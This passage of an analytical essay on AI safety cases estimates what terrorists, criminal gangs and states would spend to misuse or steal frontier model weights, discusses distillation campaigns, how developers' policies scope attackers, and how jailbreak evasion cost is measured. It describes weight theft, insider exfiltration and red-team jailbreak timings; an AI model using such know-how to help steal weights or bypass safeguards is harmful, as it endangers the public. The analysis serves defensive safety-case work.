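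The typical European cell spent no more than OC2's limit, while the typical American plot took more than three months, which is closer to OC3. These are different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attackers who spend little and take months are common, although RAND's scale assumes that time and money rise together. A safety case that assumes $10,000 and "several weeks" would get the budget about right but underestimate the time.

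### Typical and prudent budgets

It would be a mistake for a developer to assume a budget of $10,000 based on Oftedal's cells, because what an attacker spent is only a minimum for what the attacker could and would have spent. A cell that used a $3 knife in a deadly attack may have had thousands of dollars in the bank.

In almost a third of Oftedal's cases, there is explicit evidence that the cell or its members were short of money. Documents found in the Philippines in 2006 showed that Jemaah Islamiyah had dropped plans that included a chemical factory because it lacked funds. So a lack of money does keep some groups from the worst weapons, but a list of cheap attacks doesn't show how many.

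The list is also a biased sample. Oftedal studied the 40 best-documented of 110 known cells. Cheap plots may be missing from the list, since Oftedal suggests that self-funded cells are harder to detect. Self-funded cells carried out 53% of their plots, compared with 21% for cells with outside support. RAND warns that counting only detected hacking operations will systematically underestimate advanced ones. American court records similarly omit people whom prosecutors never identified.

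Even a random sample of 40 plots could easily miss the most expensive ones. If one plot in fifty costs more than $1 million, the chance that the sample includes none of these is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

A few rare attackers matter a great deal if they cause much more harm than the rest. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a certain model if it had no safeguards (all the numbers are invented):

| Budget | Attackers | Chance that each succeeds | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
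|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 900 | 1% | 10 | 90 |
| $100,000 | 90 | 2% | 100 | 180 |
| $1 million | 10 | 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **5,270** |

Suppose also that safeguards stop every attacker whose budget is at or below the assumed one, and nobody above it. Safeguards built for the typical attacker's budget of $10,000 stop 90% of the attackers but prevent less than 2% of the expected deaths. Raising the assumed budget to $100,000 stops 99% of the attackers but still prevents only 5% of the deaths. A prudent budget is high enough that the remaining harm is acceptable, which here means $1 million unless the developer would accept 5,000 expected deaths.

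The answer depends on how many people the ten richest attackers kill with each successful attack. If that number were 100 instead of 10,000, they would account for 50 of 320 expected deaths, and safeguards built to withstand a $100,000 attack would prevent 84% of the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, these ten attackers account for most of the expected deaths only if each success kills more than 540 people.

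Past attacks don't help much in choosing that number. Aum spent far more than the Madrid bombers and killed far fewer people, which is a reason to doubt that harm rises steadily with budget. But neither sarin nor a bomb spreads from person to person, as some pathogens do. An author who assumes the typical budget for a biological threat has to show that a rare, well-funded success would not be much worse than an ordinary one.

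## Estimating what a state would spend

Intelligence services don't publish what they spend on operations, so anyone writing a safety case has to estimate a state's spending indirectly. National cyber budgets give an idea of the state's capacity. Past operations show roughly what attacks cost, and the model's value limits what the state would pay to steal it.

### National budgets and headcounts

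In 2024 RAND collected figures for three states from budget reporting, testimony by the director of the FBI and a BBC interview with a North Korean defector. A newer official figure exists only for the United States. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requests $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). According to MeriTalk, a technology news site, $7.7 billion of that is for cyberspace operations.

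| State | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training | 2020 |
| United States | $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations | Request for 2027 |
| China | More than 175,000 hackers, as the FBI director implied | 2023 |
| North Korea | $400 million to $800 million a year | 2015 |

In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), the department's assistant secretary for cyber policy told Congress that China continues to invest heavily in its cyber workforce, but she gave no figure. She also cited an estimate that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, at least two and a half times the defector's highest figure for the cost of the whole programme. If the programme still costs about that much, it makes a profit, and the country's small economy does little to limit it. Sutton adds that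 the proceeds mainly pay for weapons, so the hackers may keep little of the money.

None of these totals is the budget of an operation. Most of the American money pays for defence. MeriTalk puts $12.1 billion of the $20.5 billion under headings such as the security of weapons systems and critical infrastructure. The published totals also differ. An earlier MeriTalk article, *From Golden Dome to Drones*, gives only $11.3 billion for the same year. It also gives $2.1 billion in discretionary money for US Cyber Command, where the later article gives $4.1 billion. Secret programmes probably don't explain the gap, because the department's cyber totals include them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*.

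Dividing by the number of operations doesn't help much either. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Spread over 231 operations, the $3.7 billion from 2020 comes to $16 million each. The years don't match, and some spy agencies are outside the department. Even an accurate average would be misleading, because it would be the same if one operation cost $1 billion and the other 230 cost less than $12 million each, and the theft of a leading AI model could well be the expensive one. RAND's tiers suggest that spending is this uneven, since the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely run one at OC5.

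Headcounts have a similar problem. An OC5 operation has up to 1,000 people, so 175,000 hackers could in principle staff 175 of them at once. But OC5 also requires expertise years ahead of anything public, and the total doesn't show how many of the 175,000 have it or how many people a government would assign to one target. Sutton describes an American plan to assemble "purpose-built teams" for each mission from a standing force, so commanders can change the size of a team if the target matters enough.

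The largest states' capacity to spend therefore rules out very little. OC5's limit of $1 billion is 13% of what the United States wants to spend on cyberspace operations in 2027. The wider cyber request rose 36% in one year, from $15.1 billion, and a government can also move money from elsewhere. For North Korea, $1 billion is more than the whole alleged budget but only half of what its hackers stole in 2025.

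### What past operations cost

The best-known cost estimate for a state operation is for Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but the estimate is doubtful. SecurityWeek cites a Dutch newspaper, which reported that Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told one of the paper's sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. That figure is third-hand, and two prominent security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted it. If the figure is right, Stuxnet cost one to two times RAND's limit for OC5.

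An analysis quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. On that estimate, a state that didn't mind being noticed could have done the same damage for less than half the cost. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state tries to steal model weights secretly, but a state that only needs to stay hidden until it has the file could also spend less on concealment.

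Estimates of labour are no easier to turn into a budget. In the SolarWinds operation, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence reached many organisations through one software supplier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. He inferred that number from the attackers' work, and it doesn't account for how long each engineer worked. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, 1,000 people would cost about $8 million for a month, which is within OC4's limit, or $100 million for a year, which is ten times that limit.

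Time can matter more than either money or people. Someone using the name Jia Tan volunteered on xz, a widely used open-source program, for more than two years before adding a backdoor, which an engineer noticed in March 2024. Researchers suspected a state but had no proof. Even if five people worked full-time behind that name for two and a half years, at $200,000 a year each, their labour would have cost $2.5 million. OC4 allows four times that much money but only one year, so an author who assumed an OC4 attacker would not have accounted for an operation this long.

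Market prices for previously unknown software flaws are another guide. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys such flaws, advertised up to $3 million for a way into the Chrome browser and $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. The top Chrome price is six times RAND's illustrative $500,000. Each price covers one component, and an operation may need several, or none if the attacker can bribe an employee, so adding up market prices gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the operation's total cost.

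The known cases are also an unusual sample. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An operation becomes famous when it causes visible damage or someone catches it, so a quiet theft of files may stay secret. Nobody outside government can tell whether the secret operations were cheaper or more expensive than Stuxnet.

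Expert judgement only partly fills the gap. RAND's experts agreed much more about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical access, tampering with suppliers and recruiting insiders, where states have the most to add. Only six of the 32 people RAND interviewed were government national security staff, and most of those who commented on the scores did so for fewer than half of the 38 routes to stealing weights. RAND thinks its assessments may be too low, because states have developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. An author should therefore treat the budgets for OC4 and OC5 as order-of-magnitude estimates, and check whether the argument still holds if they are several times too small.

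### The cost of one more operation

RAND stresses that states build tools once and use them many times, so even a reliable price for a past operation would be the wrong number to compare with what a state is willing to pay.

American budget documents show the same division of costs. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) lists cyber weapons and tools, sensors and infrastructure as standing projects of Cyber Command. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, an entry in a database of defence budgets, shows a 2026 request of $903 million for a programme of this kind. If Cyber Command used what the programme produced in 200 operations a year (an invented number), each operation's share would be about $4.5 million, but cancelling one operation would save almost none of that money.

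Here is how much the method of counting can matter. Suppose that a state spends $10 million on a set of tools, expects to use it 20 times before somebody exposes it, and spends another $200,000 on staff for each operation:

| What the price includes | Price of one operation |
|---|---|
| All of the development cost | $10.2 million |
| A twentieth of the development cost | $700,000 |
| Only the additional spending | $200,000 |

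Suppose the state would pay up to $1 million for a company's files. It has already paid for the tools, so it gains by attacking. Anyone who includes the price of those tools in the cost of the attack will wrongly conclude that the company is safe.

The last price is too low because it leaves out the risk of exposing the tools. If each operation has a 5% chance of exposing them, and replacing them would cost another $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000. This raises the cost of one more operation to $700,000, the same as the average cost. The two match because tools with a 5% chance of exposure per use last for 20 uses on average. Against a company with a 50% chance of exposing the tools, the cost rises to $5.2 million, and a state that values the files at $1 million should not attack.

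Reuse on this scale does happen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used one custom toolkit to scout, attack or plan attacks on more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage.

Some operations may make money for the state that runs them. According to Sutton, North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to raise funds. If one of these workers got a job at an AI developer in order to steal from it, the developer would be paying the thief's salary. A developer's own government would also need to spend little on hacking if it could send officers into the data centre. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state at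 home.

An operation against a leading AI company might still be expensive. RAND describes OC5 operations as having dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target, and a state can't spread the cost of that work over other victims. A fair estimate would include the full cost of the tailored work and the expected loss of any shared tools, but not the cost of building tools the state would have built anyway.

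### What a stolen model is worth

The author can also start from the other end and ask how much the theft would be worth. A rational state would pay at most

value of the stolen model − net value of the best alternative,

where the net value is what the alternative is worth minus what it costs. The state's gain from theft is only the improvement over what it could have had anyway.

Suppose that a state values a certain model at $3 billion. It could instead train its own model, which would arrive later. It could use open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, from a model six months behind. Or it could copy the model's behaviour through the developer's public service, a method called distillation. All the numbers are invented:

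| Option | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil the model | $2.4 billion | $100 million | $2.3 billion |
| Use open weights | $1.8 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion |
| Train its own | $2.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

The best alternative to theft is distillation, so the state would pay up to $700 million to steal the weights. Ignoring the alternatives and using the full $3 billion would overstate the budget more than fourfold.

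The $700 million limit holds only if the theft is certain to work. If it has a 50% chance of working, and the state can still distil the model after a failure, the limit falls to $350 million. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the theft is discovered and leads to sanctions costing the state $300 million, the limit falls by another $100 million, to $250 million.

This method is weak because it subtracts one large guess from another. If the distilled copy were worth $2 billion instead of $2.4 billion, a sixth less, the estimate would rise by more than half, from $700 million to $1.1 billion. The method also assumes that officials know their alternatives and compare them calmly, which a government that fears losing a war may not do.

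The $3 billion is the hardest number to defend. The Department of War has requested $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure, which hints at what governments will pay for AI. This is a poor measure of what a single model is worth, because data centres can run many models and last longer than any of them. But if a rival valued one model at even 2% of that sum, and had no good alternative, it would pay up to $920 million, nearly all of OC5's budget.

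A stolen model also loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would take $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. So it makes little sense for a state to spend two years trying to steal one particular model, but a lot of sense to spend that time gaining lasting access to its developer, because it could then copy each new model as it appears. Three models worth $700 million each, over and above the alternatives, would justify a budget of up to $2.1 billion, so an estimate that counts only the current model would be too low.

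The state could also steal the ideas instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen techniques could save a rival years of work and are harder to protect than weights, because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In the example, ideas that halved the cost of training would raise the net value of the state's own model to $1.85 billion. That is still less than the state would get from distillation, so the limit would stay at $700 million. A state that stole the weights could also learn some of the techniques from them.

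### Distillation as an alternative to theft

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing it to its Claude models without permission, through networks of fraudulent accounts. It published the first figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the rest in its September report on misuse:

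| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

At an assumed ten cents per exchange, even Alibaba's campaign would have cost only about $15 million, not including training a model on the results. Using stolen credit cards and account credentials, which Anthropic describes as common in this trade, would reduce the cost further.

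Anthropic is both the alleged victim and a competitor. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar accusation in a joint advisory (2026). They named six companies, including all four in the table, and concluded that distillation had substantially cut the time and money these companies needed to train a leading model. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Using that figure as the cost of training a model independently would make the alternative to theft look too cheap.

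The agencies say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered or paid for them. The difference matters less than it seems for estimating what China would spend on theft, because if a Chinese company has already distilled a model and the government can use the result, the government has an alternative to theft almost for free.

Distillation may also serve a state that wants a model without safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy, and that copying general reasoning can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A state that wants such abilities therefore has less reason to risk stealing the original weights.

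Outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. In the example, withholding the model would leave open-weight models as the state's best alternative and raise the most it would pay for the theft from $700 million to $1.2 billion. A developer that keeps its strongest model private to prevent misuse may therefore have to assume that a thief would spend more. The increase depends on the best model that outsiders can still use. According to the three agencies, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic does offer to the public. The closer such a public model comes to the private one, the less a state gains by stealing the private one.

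## Deciding which attackers the argument must cover

Once a developer has roughly estimated the budgets of amateurs, gangs and states, they have to say which of these attackers the system should withstand. Those attackers are in scope, and the safety argument doesn't cover the others. The developer can therefore easily strengthen a weak argument by leaving out the attackers who would break it, but there are also good reasons for leaving an attacker out.

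### Four reasons for leaving an attacker out

Developers mainly give four reasons for leaving an attacker out of the argument: the model would add little to what the attacker can already do, the attacker could not get hold of the model, the harm would be limited, or the developer could not defend against the attacker at a reasonable cost.

The first three are claims about how much harm the model adds, which is roughly

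*number of attackers × chance that each gets the model's help × uplift × harm per success.*

Uplift is how much having the model increases an attacker's chance of causing harm. If one factor in the product is tiny and the others aren't enormous, the author can safely leave the attacker out. The product does not include the cost of defence.

Suppose that five state weapons programmes each have a 20% chance of stealing a model, that the model would raise each programme's chance of success by one percentage point, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The model then adds 5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. If tests show that the model wouldn't help the programmes succeed, the figure falls to zero and the developer can ignore them without adding risk. If the developer ignores them because nobody knows how to keep them out, the figure is still 1,000. An attacker excluded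 for that reason may be as dangerous as any in scope, so the safety case should list that attacker as a remaining risk and state who has accepted it.

For biological weapons, developers mostly focus on low-skill attackers. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers converging on a threshold of "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need to create a biological threat.

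Experts have less to learn from a model than novices do, but it may still raise their chance of success by more percentage points. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and an expert team's from 50% to 51%. The novice's chance grows tenfold but rises by only 0.09 percentage points, while the team gains a full point from a relative increase of just 2%. If each success does the same damage, the model adds more harm through novices only if there are more than eleven of them for every expert team. It is therefore risky to conclude from a small relative change that a model would not meaningfully increase experts' ability.

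Uplift also depends on what the attacker would have had otherwise, and developers choose different baselines. For novices, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the best AI models of 2023.

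Google DeepMind may also consider what other companies' public models offer when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This comparison usually gives the lowest estimate of uplift, and the estimate falls further whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The safety argument could then stop covering an attacker who is no less dangerous than before. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own model adds little to it.

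Which attackers an argument must cover depends partly on their access. An argument about theft can leave out people who could never break into a data centre, but an argument about misuse must include them because they can still open an account. Employees already have some access, so developers who leave them out usually rely on other controls. For example, Google DeepMind concludes that background checks and access restrictions deal well enough with employees who might misuse its models at the danger levels it has defined so far.

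Developers often combine arguments about harm and cost. Google DeepMind accepts that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest well-resourced states. But it argues that defenders could also automate their work and that society could adapt, so stronger security, with its "costs to innovation", is probably not worthwhile. This is a reasonable kind of argument, but the framework gives no figure for either the harm or the cost, so a reviewer can't tell how much the conclusion depends on each. If it depends mostly on cost, these states would still be a threat even though the argument leaves them out.

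### The attackers in current policies

The table shows whom six developers worry that a model might help. The wording for Meta, Microsoft and Magic comes from Zhang's survey.

| Developer | Date of text | Attackers the model might help | Resources specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; for new kinds of weapon, well-resourced teams | For the teams, "millions of dollars" and recent PhDs from top programmes |
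| OpenAI | Undated | Novices with a basic relevant background; experts; for cyberattacks, small organisations | No figures |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" for weapons; nobody specific for cyberattacks | No figures |
| Meta | April 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to a group with "extensive resources" | No figures |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | From low-skilled actors to experts with PhD-level education | No figures |
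| Magic | July 2024 | For attacks on critical infrastructure, a talented computer-science undergraduate | Three months and $1 million of compute |

Magic's description of an attacker is still the most exact, though few real people fit it. The undergraduate has as much money as RAND's OC3 crime syndicate and about as much time, but works alone and spends the whole $1 million on compute. The description is useful because an evaluator could run the test by giving a capable student the model, the compute and three months. To run a similar test for a "low to medium resourced" actor, the evaluator would first have to decide what that phrase means.

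Zhang finds the same problem in developers' promises about testing. Microsoft and OpenAI promise to test their models with the kind of resources that attackers would have, but even a basic choice, such as whether to give the model five attempts at a task or 100, depends on how much time and money those attackers have. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions of attackers, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

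These definitions change quickly. Zhang's April 2026 survey quotes Anthropic's concern about "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised that threshold in May, and the policy now describes the team by its money and education. The company also lowered the level of harm at which the threshold applies, from catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19 to ones comparable to it or worse. Microsoft has also replaced the text that Zhang quotes. Its new *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to prioritising specific scenarios and threat actors when it models risks.

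A policy needs a separate list of attackers for theft, because the people whom a model would help most may not be the ones who could steal it. For any model that reaches its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. According to Frontier Risk's newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is a higher standard than before. For a model that could fully automate AI research, the company recommends RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand OC4 attackers, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. OpenAI lists measures against insiders but does not say which outsiders its security should stop.

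### How Anthropic's scope changed

Anthropic has publicly recorded its changes and, often, its reasons for them. Since 2024, it has excluded the most capable states from the thieves it commits to stopping, but its reason for doing so has changed.

The October 2024 version of the policy clarified which thieves were in scope for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the list as it stood the following May:

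- In scope: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws.

The same state could therefore be in scope for one operation and out of scope for another. Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This uplift argument depends on test results, so if tests stopped confirming it, the reason for excluding the states would no longer hold. In March 2025 Anthropic partly covered this possibility by adding a threshold for a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop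 such weapons.

**Insiders.** In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Insiders count as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The "basic" insiders who stayed in scope can do neither, so the exclusion removed the employees best placed to steal the weights.

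Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat it considered involved many people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and relatively few employees could steal the weights. Second, the threat from automated AI research involved sabotage by the AI system itself and generally did not depend on theft.

The argument about weapons holds if the insider keeps the weights or passes them to a few people. It fails if the insider publishes them, because one copy is enough to give many people an unguarded model, however few employees were able to take it. Anthropic still required anyone who needed access to the weights to get a second person's approval each time, but the exclusion meant the company no longer had to show that such measures would stop these employees.

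The original reason for excluding states weakened in February 2026. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that clearly ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible". This is weaker than finding that the model does help, but the exclusion required tests to confirm no meaningful uplift, and they had not clearly done so for these programmes.

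Better tests may not solve this. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Other developers have had the same difficulty in other fields. OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, one level above the level it had assigned to its earlier models.

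If a developer cannot rule out that its model would significantly help some attackers, its safety argument can cover them as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 giving significant help to people with basic training. By the same reasoning, safety arguments should have started to cover at least some states as attackers in 2026.

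Instead, Anthropic rewrote the policy that same month. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 security is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also considers the highest standards, such as SL5, impossible at present, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI.

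These arguments concern what a single company can afford or achieve. They may well be correct, but they have no bearing on whether states would gain from a stolen model. Anthropic's exclusion of states could once have supported a claim that the overall risk was low, but the newer reasons support only the narrower claim that the risk from the remaining attackers is low.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the same division. Anthropic commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends the same for insiders, including the chief executive. At that stage, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers,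 but it does not promise that its security will stop them. It commits to delaying development until it can make the strong argument, but only while it has a clear lead. If all its competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

The recommendations give another reason for leaving a state out. Anthropic would set security requirements by the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", and those who accept the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. This assumes that members would be unwilling to steal or would gain little by it. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how well compliance can be checked, because a government could join the regime and keep spying.

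### Objections to the rewrite

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is falling short by its own standard. He also objects to the phrase "strong argument", because Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong enough. This problem also affects scope, because changing which attackers an argument covers is one of the easiest ways to make it succeed.

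Anthropic had previously implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund think that dropping this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but they came to see it more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and the old policy already allowed it to relax its standards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains a promise it won't follow in practice.

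They also report Anthropic's point that the old policy created a bad incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause. The same incentive affects any exclusion that depends on uplift. A finding that states would gain nothing saves the developer the cost of defending against them, and the developer usually makes that finding. GAO's advice to separate those two roles applies here too.

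The rewrite removes some of this pressure, because a finding that states would benefit no longer commits Anthropic to stopping them. That makes the finding more believable but less useful, since Anthropic doesn't have to do much in response.

### When the thief is not the user

Google DeepMind uses the access test to justify limited security for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that the people who would gain most from these models have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal them. This is plausible, because Zhang's radicalised microbiologist would learn a lot from such a model but has little chance of breaking into Google.

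The conclusion follows only if the thief and the user are the same person. A capable group with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and the microbiologist would then have the model without its safeguards. To complete the argument, Google DeepMind would also have to show that capable thieves rarely succeed or rarely pass on what they take.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a given year there is a 0.1% chance that poorly resourced attackers steal the weights themselves and a 5% chance that a more capable group steals them, and that one such group in five passes the weights on. The microbiologist then has about a 1% chance of getting the weights through someone else, ten times the chance of the direct route. The two routes would be equally likely if only one capable group in fifty passed the weights on.

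How often that happens probably depends on the thief:

- A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. Publishing it would help the state's rivals and reveal the theft. Zvi speculates that some states may already have stolen weights and be hiding the fact.
- A criminal gang wants money. It could sell the weights, or threaten to publish them unless the developer pays. A gang that sells copies has a reason not to give them away, but it can't control what its customers do.
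- A hacktivist or an angry employee might publish on principle, and this is the worst case. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who can rent enough computing power can run them.

On this view, leaving states out of the argument about biological misuse is easier to defend than leaving out gangs and insiders, although states are much better at stealing weights. Anyone making Google DeepMind's argument should therefore cover every thief who is likely to share the weights, whatever the thief wants them for.

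Google DeepMind has covered part of the gap. In the same table entry, it warns that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging", and it recommends security that addresses insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. That is stronger security than its argument about poorly resourced attackers would require. The remaining risk is from states and from any group that gets past the recommended security.

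The harm from a leak also depends on what people could download anyway. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the lag is the same for dangerous abilities, publishing a stolen model makes those abilities public that much earlier. The short lag limits the damage, but a leak still leaves less time to prepare safeguards and vaccines. Google DeepMind allows for lower security if other public models are about as capable and less well protected. This is sound reasoning about how much risk one developer adds, but if every developer follows it, they can all lower their security to match the least careful one.

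### What the law requires

Lawmakers have left this choice to developers. Zhang, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, finds that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about weapons and cyber risks instead of prescribing specific technical measures. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish how they govern and reduce risks, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out the relevant parts of the Act.

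OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU code, so it shows what one large developer thinks those rules require it to publish. It defines the risks it covers by the size of the harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It mostly calls those who might cause that harm "malicious actors", and only the more detailed danger levels mention novices, experts and small organisations. It doesn't specify a budget for any of them. The security section names insiders but no class of outsider.

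If this document is enough to comply, a developer can meet its public duties without saying whether its security would stop a criminal gang or a state. For the EU, the document is only a public summary of a fuller framework, which may be more specific.

Newer laws may not define attackers independently of the industry either. Williams and Freund write that the developers' own safety policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act.

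The harm thresholds are still useful when writing a safety argument. If an attacker could plausibly kill more than 50 people with a model's help, the developer can hardly justify leaving that attacker out by saying the harm would be limited. The developer would have to show that the attacker gains little from the model or cannot get access to it, or else admit to having no adequate defence.

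## Measuring what it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

Once a developer has decided which attackers the safeguards must stop, it has to find out how much effort those attackers would need. This effort, called the evasion cost, is the time or money it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. To measure it, testers choose the requests, define what counts as a successful answer, attack the model by hand or with software, and record how much time or money they spent before they succeeded. Each of these choices can change the result a great deal.

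### How the design of a test changes the result

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards may depend most on the topic of the requests. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, that the Institute's red team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful topics. The developer had put extra work into biology. If it had used the five-hour figure to describe its safeguards in general, it would have overstated the time needed to break them on the other topics about thirtyfold.

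Questions on the same subject also differ in how hard it is to get a model to answer them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants got an answer to the hardest question in only four of their reports, and to the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered to do harm.

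A stricter definition of success raises the measured effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic compared each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards. Nine of the 113 reports contained successful answers to more than six questions when an answer needed only half as much detail to count, but none contained more than five when it needed a similar level of detail. The right threshold depends on which attackers the safety argument covers, because an expert may be able to use half an answer that would be worthless to a novice.

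Testers also differ from real attackers in ways that can make the measured effort too low or too high. For work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some of them removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor the model. Few attackers would have any of this, so most would probably need more time than the Institute did. But a tester with a deadline may give up on a model that a determined attacker would keep working on.

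Finally, whoever runs the test has to decide which kinds of effort and spending to count. Recording only the fees for using the model leaves out a week of an expert's work, while recording only the hours people worked leaves out most of the expense of a large automated search.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

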